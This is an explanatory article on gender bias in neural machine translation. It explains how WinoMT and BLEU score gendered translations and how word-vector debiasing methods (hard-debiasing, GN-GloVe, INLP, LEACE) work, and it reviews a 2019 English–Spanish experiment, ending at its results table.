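# Removing gender bias from neural machine translation: gender-neutral models, gender cues in the sentence, and BLEU scores

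## How a translation system chooses gender and what BLEU counts

Machine translation shows gender bias when it chooses masculine or feminine words by stereotype or frequency, even when the text indicates the other gender. This happens mostly when the source language doesn't specify a person's gender and the target language requires it. Most studies look at translation from English into languages such as Spanish, German or Italian, and a typical error is to use the masculine word for "doctor" when the doctor is a woman.

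Some methods for reducing gender bias remove gender associations from the translation model. The hope is that a model that no longer associates "doctor" with men will use words like "she" in the sentence to choose the gender. But "she" helps only because the model associates it with women, and careless removal could erase that association too. To check whether the model still uses such cues, researchers rely largely on two measures: WinoMT, a test set for counting correctly translated genders, and BLEU, a general quality score based on how many words match a reference translation.

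### Why English "friend" forces a choice

In *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* (1959), the linguist Roman Jakobson illustrated the difficulty with the sentence "I hired a worker". A translator working into Russian has to know whether the worker was a man or a woman, because they must choose between a masculine and a feminine noun. An English speaker may find the question "irrelevant or indiscreet". Jakobson concluded that languages differ in "what they must convey" and hardly at all in what they can convey.

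*Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, a 2021 survey by Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, sorts languages into three groups by how they mark gender. Genderless languages such as Turkish and Finnish mark it only in a few words like "sister" and "brother". English, in the second group, also marks it in pronouns. Grammatical gender languages such as Spanish and Arabic also mark it on articles, adjectives and sometimes verbs. So "He is a good friend" and "She is a good friend" differ by one word in English and are identical in Turkish. In Spanish, the article, adjective and noun all change, from *un buen amigo* to *una buena amiga*. Similarly, a translator chooses between *der Arzt* and *die Ärztin* for "the doctor" in German, and between *il bibliotecario* and *la bibliotecaria* for "the librarian" in Italian.

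The English sentence often contains a gender cue, a word that shows the person's gender. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (Saunders and Byrne, 2020) gives the example "The doctor told the nurse that she had been busy". A human translator would take "she" to be the doctor and write the feminine *die Ärztin*. The masculine *der Arzt* is therefore a translation error, just as a wrong number or name would be.

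Their other example, "The doctor had been busy", has no gender cue, so neither German form is a mistranslation. Human translators face the same problem. Daphne du Maurier never states the gender of the cook in *Rebecca*, and Savoldi and colleagues recount that translators into five grammatical gender languages made the cook a man or a woman as they saw fit. With software, only the pattern over many such sentences is informative. A system that writes the masculine nearly every time has a masculine prior gender preference. *ConGA* (2026), a set of guidelines for annotating gender in translations, reports this pattern in the two language models it examined.

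One English sentence with a gender cue is important in later experiments: "I've known her for a long time, my friend works as an accounting clerk." It comes from a test set in *Equalizing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation with Word Embeddings Techniques* (Escudé Font and Costa-jussà, 2019). The reference translation is "La conozco desde hace mucho tiempo, mi amiga trabaja como contable." The reader has to assume that "her" and "my friend" are the same person. *Contable* has the same form for men and women, so the Spanish sentence shows her gender only in *la* and *amiga*. A system that follows a stereotype about accountants can translate everything else correctly and still write *amigo* instead of *amiga*.

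### Where in the model the choice happens

A neural translation model works on numbers, so it first replaces each word, or piece of a word, with a word vector, which is a list of a few hundred numbers (512 in the 2019 experiment). Training gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. If the training texts mention nurses mostly alongside "she" and "her", the vector for "nurse" reflects some of that association, which is one way a stereotype gets into the model.

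The classic design has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder processes the English sentence and recomputes each word's vector by mixing in the vectors of the other words, a step called attention. This lets "her" change the vector of "friend" a few words later. The decoder then produces the Spanish sentence one word at a time, and each word depends on the encoder's vectors and the Spanish words already produced.

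The decoder works from left to right, so an early mistake can affect later words. Saunders and Byrne show their baseline system translating "The cleaner hates the developer because she always leaves the room dirty" into German. The system makes the developer masculine, *den Entwickler*, and then translates the unambiguous "she" as *er*, "he". In Romance languages, the article usually determines the gender of the noun that follows. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, checked the Italian, French and Spanish output of recent models and found that article and noun agreed in gender in 97 to 100% of cases.

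Gender associations can therefore sit in the vectors of the English words, in the vectors of the target-language words, or in the many layers of weights between them. Removing them from one place does not remove them from the others. Most of today's leading systems are decoder-only language models, as Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*. These models have no separate encoder; a single network reads the English text and continues in the target language. They still have word vectors and attention, so the same questions arise, but a method that edits the encoder cannot be applied to them directly.

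### Two meanings of "gender-neutral"

The literature uses "gender-neutral" both for models and for translations, and the two uses have little in common.

A gender-neutral model is one with gender associations removed from its vectors or weights. Escudé Font and Costa-jussà use the term this way. They hoped that such a model would correctly translate "my friend" as *amiga* when "her" in the sentence shows that the friend is a woman, because no stereotype would override that cue. The model's output is still gendered. Given "The doctor had been busy", it has to choose between *der Arzt* and *die Ärztin*.

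A gender-neutral translation states no gender. Sometimes the target language already has a neutral wording, such as French *l'artiste*, which can refer to a man or a woman. Sometimes the writer has to use a new form, such as "Elle es une buene amigue", which Savoldi and colleagues give as a Spanish version of the "good friend" sentence. A model can produce *l'artiste* even if it is thoroughly stereotyped, and may never produce *amigue* even if it has no gender associations. A neutral translation of the sentence about the accounting clerk would also lose information, because the English says that the friend is a woman.

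### How WinoMT scores a system

Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, built WinoMT by joining two existing English test sets, Winogender and WinoBias, which check whether software can work out whom a pronoun refers to. A typical sentence is "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation". Of the 3,888 sentences, 240 are labelled "neutral". The rest are split almost equally between masculine and feminine cases, and balanced between stereotypical cases (a female nurse) and anti-stereotypical ones (a female doctor). *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) warns that accuracy means little on the neutral sentences, because the target languages rarely have a neutral form for people.

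After the system has translated everything, an alignment program estimates which words in the translation correspond to "the doctor". A morphological analyser, which labels words with their grammatical features, then determines the gender of those words. For example, *el doctor* is masculine and *la doctora* is feminine. The scoring program compares this gender with that of the English pronoun. It checks only the occupation word, so when Google Translate wrote *el panadero* for a female baker and then referred to the baker as *ella* ("she"), WinoMT recorded an error. It would have accepted a feminine word for "baker" followed by the wrong pronoun.

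The procedure needs no human reference translations, so it is easy to extend to new languages. Without references, however, researchers cannot compute BLEU on WinoMT, as Saunders and Byrne note. A study that reports both scores has therefore measured them on different texts. If the WinoMT score improves while BLEU holds steady, the BLEU score does not show how well the system translated the WinoMT sentences.

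Automatic gender labelling makes some errors. Stanovsky and colleagues had native speakers mark the gender in 100 translations for each system and language, and the automatic label agreed with theirs 87% of the time on average. The speakers agreed with each other only slightly more often, 90% of the time. Automatic labelling can fail when the wording doesn't show gender. Without vowel marks, Hebrew spells the male and the female baker identically, the article *l'* in French and Italian is the same for both genders, and Spanish *sastre* (tailor) has no feminine form. When the analyser detects no gender, the standard procedure counts an error. In the March 2026 tests by Manna and colleagues, this happened in 9 to 13% of sentences, depending on the model, which is enough to obscure a small difference between two systems.

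Three figures summarise the result. Accuracy is the share of sentences in which the occupation word has the right gender. ΔG is the F1 score on masculine cases minus the F1 score on feminine cases. Feminine F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of people who should be feminine that the system translates as feminine, and the share of people it translates as feminine that should be. ΔS is the score on stereotypical cases minus the score on anti-stereotypical ones. Both gaps should be near zero. Stanovsky and colleagues use F1 for ΔS as well, while Saunders and Byrne describe it as a gap in accuracy, so values from different papers are not always comparable.

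But a gap near zero is not always a good result. The table gives the figures for three imaginary systems on a simplified test. Every sentence in the test occurs once with "he" and once with "she", and equal numbers of occupations are stereotyped as male and as female.

| Imaginary system | Accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes 95% of people masculine, whatever the pronoun or occupation | 50% | 56 | 0 |
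| Always gives the stereotypical gender | 50% | 0 | 100 |
| Always follows the pronoun | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The first system gets nearly all the male mechanics right and nearly all the female nurses wrong, so it scores 50% on the stereotypical cases. It also scores 50% on the anti-stereotypical cases, where it gets the male nurses right and the female mechanics wrong. The difference between the two scores, ΔS, is zero, although the system chose genders without using any of the pronouns. Saunders and Byrne describe this weakness and add the ratio of masculine to feminine outputs as a safeguard. SYSTRAN's Arabic translations in the original study came close to this pattern, with a ΔS of only 5.3 and a ΔG of 49.4. A lower ΔS after debiasing therefore shows very little unless the paper also reports accuracy and ΔG, because the system may have started translating everybody as a man.

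Accuracy is also an imperfect measure, since the first two systems both reach 50% without using the pronoun. Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, proposed a stricter measure, minimal pair accuracy. They paired sentences that differ only in the pronoun, such as "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books" and the same sentence with "he". The system gets credit only if it writes *la bibliotecaria* for the first and *il bibliotecario* for the second. A system that ignores the pronoun translates "the librarian" the same way both times and scores zero.

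The March 2026 study measured the prior gender preference on its own by replacing the pronouns in WinoMT with "they" and "them" and counting how many occupations were translated as masculine. A model can have a strong masculine preference and still translate a person as feminine when "she" refers to them. In the tests that Manna and colleagues published in November 2026, the translation model TowerPlus made 89 to 93% of people masculine when there was no cue, the strongest such preference among the models tested, but it also had the highest minimal pair accuracy. A debiasing method therefore needs separate evidence that it weakens the preference and that it strengthens the use of the cue.

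### The BLEU formula and one sentence

BLEU is far older than research on gender bias in neural machine translation and has nothing to do with gender. It is based on the idea that a machine translation is better the closer it comes to a professional human translation of the same text. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, found a correlation of 0.99 between BLEU and English readers' ratings on a set of Chinese–English translations. That figure compares the overall scores of three machines and two human translators over many sentences, so it is not evidence of how BLEU treats a single word.

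BLEU measures closeness by counting runs of tokens, a token being a word or a punctuation mark. For each run length *n* from 1 to 4, the precision *pₙ* is the number of runs in the output that also occur in the reference, divided by the number of runs in the output. A run earns credit at most as often as the reference contains it, so repeating a common word does not help. The formula is

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \times (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}$$

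usually multiplied by 100. BP is the brevity penalty. It equals 1 when the output is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise $e^{1-r/c}$, where *r* is the length of the reference and *c* the length of the output.

The reference above has 13 tokens: "La conozco desde hace mucho tiempo , mi amiga trabaja como contable ." Suppose the system writes the same sentence but with *amigo* instead of *amiga*. The wrong word is in one run of length 1, two runs of length 2, and so on, and none of those runs match the reference.

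| Run length | Runs in the output | Runs containing *amigo* | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 1 | 12/13 |
| 2 | 12 | 2 | 10/12 |
| 3 | 11 | 3 | 8/11 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 6/10 |

The four precisions multiply to about 0.336, and the fourth root of that is 0.76. The translation and the reference are the same length, so there is no brevity penalty, and BLEU is about 76.

Getting the friend's gender wrong changes one letter and lowers the score from 100 to 76, but any wrong word in that position would lower it by the same amount, because it would break the same ten runs. *Mi perro trabaja*, "my dog works", also scores 76. Replacing *como contable* with *de contable*, which is equally good Spanish, gives 79. If the system gets *amiga* right but begins with *Lo conozco*, "I know him", the score is 91, because a word at the edge of the sentence belongs to fewer runs. The formula counts one wrong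 token in each of these variants, and only the token's position affects the score.

### How the loss shrinks over a test set

*A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) describes the usual practice: one reference per sentence, matching runs of up to four tokens, and a single score for the whole test set. BLEU adds up the matches across all sentences before computing precision, so a handful of wrong genders has very little effect on the score.

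Let the output for the whole test set have *N* tokens, and suppose that *E* words that used to match the reference now have the wrong gender. The number of tokens stays the same, so the brevity penalty does too. For small changes, the relative loss in BLEU is the average of the relative losses in the four precisions:

$$\frac{\Delta \text{BLEU}}{\text{BLEU}} \approx \frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\frac{\Delta p_n}{p_n}$$

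A word in the middle of a sentence belongs to *n* runs of length *n*. Many of these runs already failed to match the reference because the system worded the surrounding text differently, so they cannot be lost as matches. The derivation assumes that gendered words match the reference like any other words. A run of length *n* matches with probability *pₙ* and a single word with probability *p₁*. Since the run can match only if the word does, the probability that the run matched, given that the word did, is *pₙ/p₁*.

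The *E* errors therefore destroy about *E · n · pₙ/p₁* matching runs out of roughly *N*. Dividing by *N* gives the loss in *pₙ*, and dividing again by *pₙ* leaves a relative loss of *nE/(p₁N)*. The average of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 2.5, so

$$\frac{\Delta \text{BLEU}}{\text{BLEU}} \approx \frac{2.5\,E}{p_1 N}$$

For example, 100 wrong words in an output of 70,000 tokens, with a BLEU score of 30 and a single-word precision of 0.62, would lower the score by 250/43,400, or 0.58%, which is 0.17 BLEU points. The length and the score are realistic. The Spanish side of the news test set that Escudé Font and Costa-jussà used has 71,000 words in 3,000 sentences, and their baseline system scored 29.78. The precision is assumed.

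The true loss could be smaller or larger. It is smaller when wrong genders come in clusters, as they often do in Spanish. Writing *el doctor* instead of *la doctora* gets two words wrong, but they share most of their runs, so the pair lowers BLEU about 30% less than two separate errors would. There is no loss when the word already failed to match the reference. If the reference has *médica* and the system wrote *doctora*, changing that to *doctor* leaves BLEU unchanged, even though the gender is now wrong. The loss is larger when gendered words are part of stock phrases that the system otherwise reproduces exactly.

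None of this changes the order of magnitude. Post scored the same system output after splitting and normalising the text in several common ways, and the BLEU score moved by about one point on average and by up to 1.8. That maximum is about ten times the effect of the hundred wrong genders. On the same assumptions, a system would have to correct about 580 words to gain one BLEU point from gender alone, or roughly one word for every five sentences of the news test set.

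## What removing gender from word vectors should do in theory

Escudé Font and Costa-jussà had hopes for a gender-neutral model because they hypothesised that a biased system disregards the context. Whether neutralising a system makes it follow the gender cue in the sentence depends on what the method removes. A model with two numbers can show why.

### A prior and a cue

Suppose a system has to choose between a masculine and a feminine word for "doctor". Let *p* be the probability of the feminine form, and let its log-odds be a sum of two terms:

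$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{prior} + \text{cue}$$

The prior is the occupation's contribution to the log-odds and corresponds to the prior gender preference. The cue is the pronoun's contribution. Log-odds of zero mean a probability of 0.5, and positive values favour the feminine. Suppose "doctor" has a prior of −2.0, "she" adds 1.5 and "he" subtracts 1.5. In a sentence with "doctor" and "she", the log-odds are −0.5, so *p*, the probability of the feminine, is 1/(1 + e^0.5), or 0.38.

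| What the method removes | Probability of the feminine with "she" | Probability of the masculine with "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| The prior | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Half of the prior and half of the cue | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| Both terms | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only the cue | 0.12 | 0.88 |

A translation system normally outputs the most probable wording, so if the feminine form has a probability of 0.38, the system almost always translates "doctor" as masculine. Removing the prior corrects this. It also lowers the probability of the masculine form for male doctors, but only to 0.82, so their translations stay masculine. Removing both terms makes the two forms equally likely.

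Halving both terms, or shrinking them by any other common factor, brings the probability closer to one half but changes no translations, because the sum keeps its sign. A method can correct a wrong translation only if it weakens the prior more than the cue.

The table also shows that a biased system can still use context. The pronoun "she" raises the probability of the feminine from 0.12 to 0.38, which is still too low for the system to choose it. If the cue's weight were 2.5 instead of 1.5, the system would translate the female doctor correctly even with the same prior. This may be the case for TowerPlus, which followed pronouns despite a strong masculine preference. Neutralising such a system would correct little.

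The sum can usefully describe how real networks behave, although they don't store the prior and the cue as two separate numbers. *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) fitted a similar sum to the pronoun choices of language models, with one term for stereotypes and one for factual gender. For each method below, the question is which term it removes.

### Hard-debiasing: subtract a gender direction

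Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker*, used word vectors of 300 numbers trained on Google News. They took ten word pairs, such as she–he, woman–man and daughter–son, and subtracted one vector in each pair from the other. One direction accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences, though they were not parallel. The gender direction *g* is the vector of length 1 in that direction.

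The second step, neutralising, changes every word that is not gendered by definition. It subtracts the part of the word's vector that lies along *g* and rescales the rest to length 1:

$$\vec w \leftarrow \frac{\vec w-(\vec w\cdot g)\,g}{\lVert \vec w-(\vec w\cdot g)\,g\rVert}$$

In an invented example where each vector has two numbers, the vectors for "she" and "he" differ only in the first number, so *g* is (1, 0).

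| Word | Original vector | Neutralising occupations only | Neutralising every word |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| doctor | (−0.28, 0.96) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| she | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| he | (−0.8, 0.6) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) |

Similarity is usually measured by multiplying two vectors number by number and adding up the results. Originally, "nurse" has a similarity of 0.96 with "she" and 0 with "he". After the occupations are neutralised, both figures are 0.6. "Nurse" and "doctor" become identical only because the example has so few dimensions; with 300 numbers, they would still differ in many other ways. "She" and "he" differ in little besides gender, so neutralising them as well would make them nearly identical even in 300 dimensions and remove the gender cue.

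Hard-debiasing avoids this by leaving words like "she", "her" and "mother" out of the second step. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked 218 such words from a vocabulary of 26,377 and trained a classifier to find more in the full vocabulary of three million.

The last step, equalising, applies to pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". It makes the two words identical except for gender, and gives them equal and opposite amounts of that. If *ν* is the average of the pair with its gender part removed, the new vectors are

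$$\nu \pm \sqrt{1-\lVert\nu\rVert^2}\;g$$

For example, let "grandmother" be (0.6, 0.8) and "grandfather" (−0.8, 0.6). Then *ν* is (0, 0.7), and the new vectors are (0.71, 0.7) and (−0.71, 0.7). A neutralised "babysit" at (0, 1) had a similarity of 0.8 with "grandmother" and 0.6 with "grandfather" before equalising, and has 0.7 with both afterwards. The two words remain far apart in gender, so a translation model can still use either as a cue. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out a drawback of equalising. English speakers can "grandfather a regulation" but not "grandmother" one, and the method blurs that difference.

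In theory, hard-debiasing therefore removes the prior and keeps the cue. It also reduced stereotyping in the analogies used to test it. The original vectors completed "he is to doctor as she is to ..." with "nurse", and the debiased ones with "physician". Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 she–he analogies stereotypical before debiasing and 6% after.

The weak point is the list of exempt words, because a gendered word missing from it loses its gender. *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) may show this happening. The researchers used word vectors to pick the pair most like "he – she" from four candidates, one of which was gendered by definition, like "waiter – waitress". On 40 questions built from two pairs held out of their own method's training, ordinary vectors gave the right answer 57.5% of the time and hard-debiased ones only 25%. This evidence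 is thin because the test had so few questions and only two gendered pairs.

The list matters even more for the target language. If the Spanish *doctora* is not on it, neutralising moves the word towards *doctor*, and the decoder has to choose between those two words. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied only English and left languages with grammatical gender to later work.

### GN-GloVe: reserve a coordinate for gender

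Zhao and colleagues built the separation into the training of the vectors. They started from GloVe, a standard method that adjusts word vectors until the product of two vectors approximates the logarithm of how often the two words occur near each other. Their variant, GN-GloVe, splits each vector *w* into a long part *w⁽ᵃ⁾*, meant to be neutral, and a reserved part *w⁽ᵍ⁾* for gender, which in their experiments was a single number. Training minimises

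$$J = J_G + \lambda_d J_D + \lambda_e J_E$$

*J_G* is the ordinary GloVe objective, and the two λs, both set to 0.8, control the weight of the additions. The first addition pushes words that are masculine by definition and words that are feminine by definition apart in the reserved coordinate:

$$J_D = -\Big\lVert \sum_{w\in\Omega_M} w^{(g)}-\sum_{w\in\Omega_F} w^{(g)}\Big\rVert_1$$

Ω_M and Ω_F are the two groups of words. The minus sign means that a larger distance gives a lower *J*, and a limit of −1 to 1 on every number keeps the distance from growing forever. The second addition concerns the neutral words, Ω_N:

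$$J_E = \sum_{w\in\Omega_N}\big(v_g^{\top} w^{(a)}\big)^2$$

Here *v_g* is the average difference between the long parts of the vectors for paired masculine and feminine words, recomputed at the start of each pass through the data. The term penalises the vector for "doctor" or "nurse" if it has a component along *v_g*, whether masculine or feminine.

"She" and "her" keep their gender, mostly in the reserved coordinate. But no term forces that coordinate to zero for "doctor", and Zhao and colleagues show that "doctor" and "housekeeper" lean towards different genders there. A translation model that receives the whole vector can therefore still use the stereotype. Deleting the coordinate would prevent this, but it would also remove the clearest gender signal in "she". Some of the pronoun's gender information would probably remain in the other coordinates, since *J_E* constrains only the neutral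 words.

### INLP and LEACE: erase whatever predicts the label

Both hard-debiasing and GN-GloVe rely on people to say what gender looks like, through word pairs. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let a classifier find it. Their method, iterative nullspace projection or INLP, trains a linear classifier to predict a gender label from the vectors. If *w* is the direction the classifier uses, scaled to length 1, the method multiplies every vector by

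$$P = I - ww^{\top}$$

where *I* is the matrix that leaves vectors unchanged. This is the same subtraction as in the two-number example, with *w* in place of *g*. A new classifier can usually still find some gender in what is left, so the method trains one, removes its direction too, and repeats until the classifiers do no better than guessing.

Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on GloVe vectors, and a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, about chance. Ten rounds of INLP, which learns the directions to remove, brought accuracy down to 54.4%, while removing ten directions taken from hand-picked pairs left it at 80.7%. However, a small non-linear network still recovered the gender label 85% of the time after all 35 rounds, and translation models are also non-linear.

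INLP has no list of exempt words, so it removes gender from pronouns and first names too. The nearest neighbour of "himself" was "him" before the projection and "herself" afterwards. The closest words to "Robert" were "Richard", "William" and "James" before the projection, and the closest afterwards was "Pattinson". A translator needs the gender information in a name or pronoun when it is the only gender cue in the sentence.

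Repeated projections may also be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection removing the difference between the average masculine and average feminine vectors hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed other words' neighbours less.

*LEACE* (2023) explains why one projection can be enough. A linear classifier's average output for a group of vectors equals its output for the group's average vector. If the two groups have the same average, no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss function. The converse also holds. The averages are equal exactly when the gender label has zero covariance with every number in the vector.

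Many transformations achieve zero covariance, and LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the vectors least on average:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}W\,(x-\mathbb{E}[X])$$

Read from right to left, the formula subtracts the average vector and multiplies by *W*, which whitens the data so that it varies equally in all directions. *P* then picks out the part that covaries with the gender label *Z*, and *W⁺* undoes the whitening. The result is the part to subtract from *x*.

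Whitening matters when the numbers in a vector are correlated. Suppose two numbers each have mean 0 and variance 1, their covariance is 0.5, and only the first covaries with gender. An ordinary projection sets the first number to zero, which gives a mean squared change of 1. LEACE replaces the first number with half of the second, which is the best linear estimate of the first, so (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.4, 0.8). The replacement carries no linear information about gender, because the second number has none, and the mean squared change is 0.75.

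*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE removes at most one direction when there are two genders. LEACE can remove far fewer dimensions than INLP. To erase part-of-speech information from a language model, *LEACE* removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360.

However, a small change is not necessarily selective. INLP and LEACE remove whatever goes with the label, so whether they remove the cue depends on the label. Ravfogel and colleagues labelled the 7,500 words that leaned furthest towards "she" as feminine and the 7,500 that leaned furthest towards "he" as masculine. These labels don't distinguish "receptionist", which is feminine by stereotype, from "mother", which is feminine by definition. In the two-number model, using them targets both the prior and the cue for removal. LEACE only makes the averages of the two groups equal, so "she" and "he" may still differ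 in other directions, but the method does nothing to preserve that difference.

One remedy is to apply the finished transformation only to occupation words. *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* (2024) did this inside a translation model, where altering the whole vocabulary had produced garbled text. This keeps the gender information in "she" as long as the method works on the input vectors. Deeper in the encoder, attention has mixed information from "she" into the vector of "doctor", so erasing gender from that vector can remove both the stereotype and the cue. Limisiewicz and colleagues designed their dual debiasing for this problem.

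### Why "nurse" stays close to "receptionist"

Even for the prior, removing the gender direction may accomplish less than it seems to. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argued that hard-debiasing and GN-GloVe mostly hide the stereotype. After debiasing, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", because changing one direction leaves most distances between words unchanged.

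One test used the 500 most masculine and the 500 most feminine words, excluding words gendered by definition. A program sorted their debiased vectors into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original gender leanings with 92.5% accuracy for hard-debiasing and 85.6% for GN-GloVe. In another test, a non-linear classifier learned the leanings of 1,000 words and predicted those of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy on the hard-debiased vectors and 96.5% on GN-GloVe.

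INLP does better here on some measures. It broke up the two clusters almost completely, but among occupations, the correlation between a word's original gender leaning and the leanings of its 100 nearest neighbours only fell from 0.85 to 0.73.

The critique means that a translation model can easily relearn the prior. In the training data, "doctor" usually corresponds to a masculine word in Spanish. Even without the clusters, the model could learn a separate preference for each occupation, because the vectors of "doctor" and "nurse" must differ for it to translate them. The clusters make this easier, because a preference learned for "nurse" carries over to "receptionist". Starting training from neutral vectors therefore cannot guarantee a neutral system.

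But Gonen and Goldberg measured what gender information could be recovered from the vectors, not how heavily a translation model relies on it. A prior of −2.0 and a prior of −0.5 could both leave the occupations in perfect clusters, but with a cue of +1.5, only the −2.0 prior produces the wrong translation. The tests also didn't measure whether the cue survives, since they excluded words like "mother" and "queen".

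### From vectors to tasks

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether less bias in word vectors means less bias in the systems that use them, across hundreds of trained models. They measured bias in the vectors with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares, for example, how close career words and family words are to male and female terms. They then made the vectors more or less biased, used them to train a system for a task, and measured the gap in its performance between groups.

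The tasks were coreference resolution (working out whom a pronoun refers to) in English and hate speech detection in English and Spanish. No relationship held across all the comparisons. For coreference, there was a moderate positive correlation with word2vec vectors and none with fastText vectors. For hate speech, most comparisons showed no correlation and some showed a negative one.

Later studies suggest the mismatch came partly from measuring different things. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with the same words in both measurements and found moderate to high correlations for coreference, but still little or none for hate speech. Even vectors with a WEAT score of zero left a gap of about 0.1 in F1. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that a strong correlation disappeared when the researchers measured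 the model's internal bias on a different dataset.

None of these tests involved translation. Coreference is the closest task, since a translator also has to connect "she" with "the doctor", and two of the methods have been tested on it directly. Zhao and colleagues trained a coreference system with different vectors and tested it on WinoBias, one of the two sources of WinoMT. The figures are F1 scores in per cent.

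| Vectors | Stereotypical sentences | Anti-stereotypical sentences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 76.2 | 46.0 | 30.2 |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | 70.6 | 54.9 | 15.7 |
| GN-GloVe | 72.4 | 51.9 | 20.5 |
| GN-GloVe without the gender coordinate | 70.0 | 53.9 | 16.1 |

This is roughly what the two-number model predicts for a weaker prior. The system loses some stereotypical cases, gains more anti-stereotypical ones, and does slightly better on average. The result also counts against a strong reading of *Lipstick on a Pig*. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues left both methods out of their experiments because the clusters led them to expect that the methods would change WEAT scores but not the bias in a task. Yet hard-debiasing cut the gap on WinoBias by almost half.

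About half of the gap remained, however, and further training can bring bias back. *LEACE* tested a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies, and measured bias as the difference between women and men in how often the classifier correctly predicted their profession, averaged over professions. Erasing gender from the vectors reduced this difference from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers refitted the classifier on the erased vectors, accuracy rose slightly and the difference went back up to 0.158. A translation model trained on debiased vectors has much more opportunity to relearn the stereotype, particularly if training also keeps updating the vectors, as it did in the 2019 translation experiment.

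## The 2019 English–Spanish experiment with debiased word vectors

Escudé Font and Costa-jussà presented their experiment in August 2019 at the First Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing, in Florence. They described it as the first study to propose debiasing techniques for machine translation. They tested whether a system that starts training from debiased word vectors translates "my friend" with the right gender, and whether it still translates news as well as before. Their best debiased system gained almost one BLEU point, but a system with ordinary pre-trained vectors gained nearly as much. The systems with high BLEU scores were not the ones that followed gender cues best.

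### Ten systems and a thousand occupations

Escudé Font and Costa-jussà based their hypothesis on the sentence "She works in a hospital, my friend is a doctor". They expected a biased system to disregard the context and translate "friend" as *amigo* because of the word "doctor", but as *amiga* if the friend was a nurse. A neutral system would use the word "she" and translate both sentences correctly.

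The researchers trained ten English–Spanish systems on 16,554,790 sentence pairs from United Nations documents, the European Parliament, web pages and news. All ten were Transformers, the standard type of encoder–decoder network, and used the OpenNMT toolkit's default settings. Training took three to five days on four graphics processors.

The baseline system learned its word vectors from scratch as it learned to translate. The other nine started from vectors that the researchers had already trained on the same texts. Each of the nine used plain GloVe vectors, hard-debiased GloVe vectors (with the gender component removed unless the word is gendered by definition) or GN-GloVe vectors (which keep gender mostly in one reserved coordinate). The researchers tested each kind in the encoder, the decoder and both.

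The decoder needed debiased Spanish vectors, but both methods rely on lists of English words. The researchers translated the lists by hand and changed pairs that did not work in Spanish. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, a review from the same summer, Sun, Gaut and colleagues (2019) considered it unclear whether either method could be extended to languages with grammatical gender, such as Spanish.

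The researchers measured translation quality with BLEU on 3,000 news sentences. To test gender, they used the template "I've known her for a long time, my friend works as a ...", followed by an occupation from a US government list. Other versions replaced "her" with "him", "Mary" or "John". They report a test size of about 1,000 sentences, which is probably the number for each version, because some of the reported shares are 99.9% and that requires at least 667 sentences. A difference of 0.1 percentage points would then correspond to about one sentence.

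### BLEU and gender side by side

The original paper reports BLEU and gender results in separate tables. The table below combines them and shows the share of sentences in which each system translated "friend" as *amiga*. After "him" and "John", every system produced *amigo* at least 99.9% of the time.

| Vectors | Where | BLEU | *Amiga* after "her" (%) | *Amiga* after "Mary" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
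| None (baseline) | – | 29.78 | 99.8 | 69.5 |
| Plain GloVe | Encoder | 30.21 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Plain GloVe | Decoder | 30.24 | 95.0 | 4.0 |
| Plain GloVe | Both | 30.62 | 100.0 | 90.0 |
| Hard-debiased | Encoder | 30.16 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Hard-debiased | Decoder | 30.09 | 12.0 | 0.0 |
| Hard-debiased | Both | 29.95 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| GN-GloVe | Encoder | 29.12 | 100.0 | 7.7 |
| GN-GloVe | Decoder | 30.13 | 97.2 | 51.8 |
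| GN-GloVe | Both | 30.74 | 99.6 | 56.4 |

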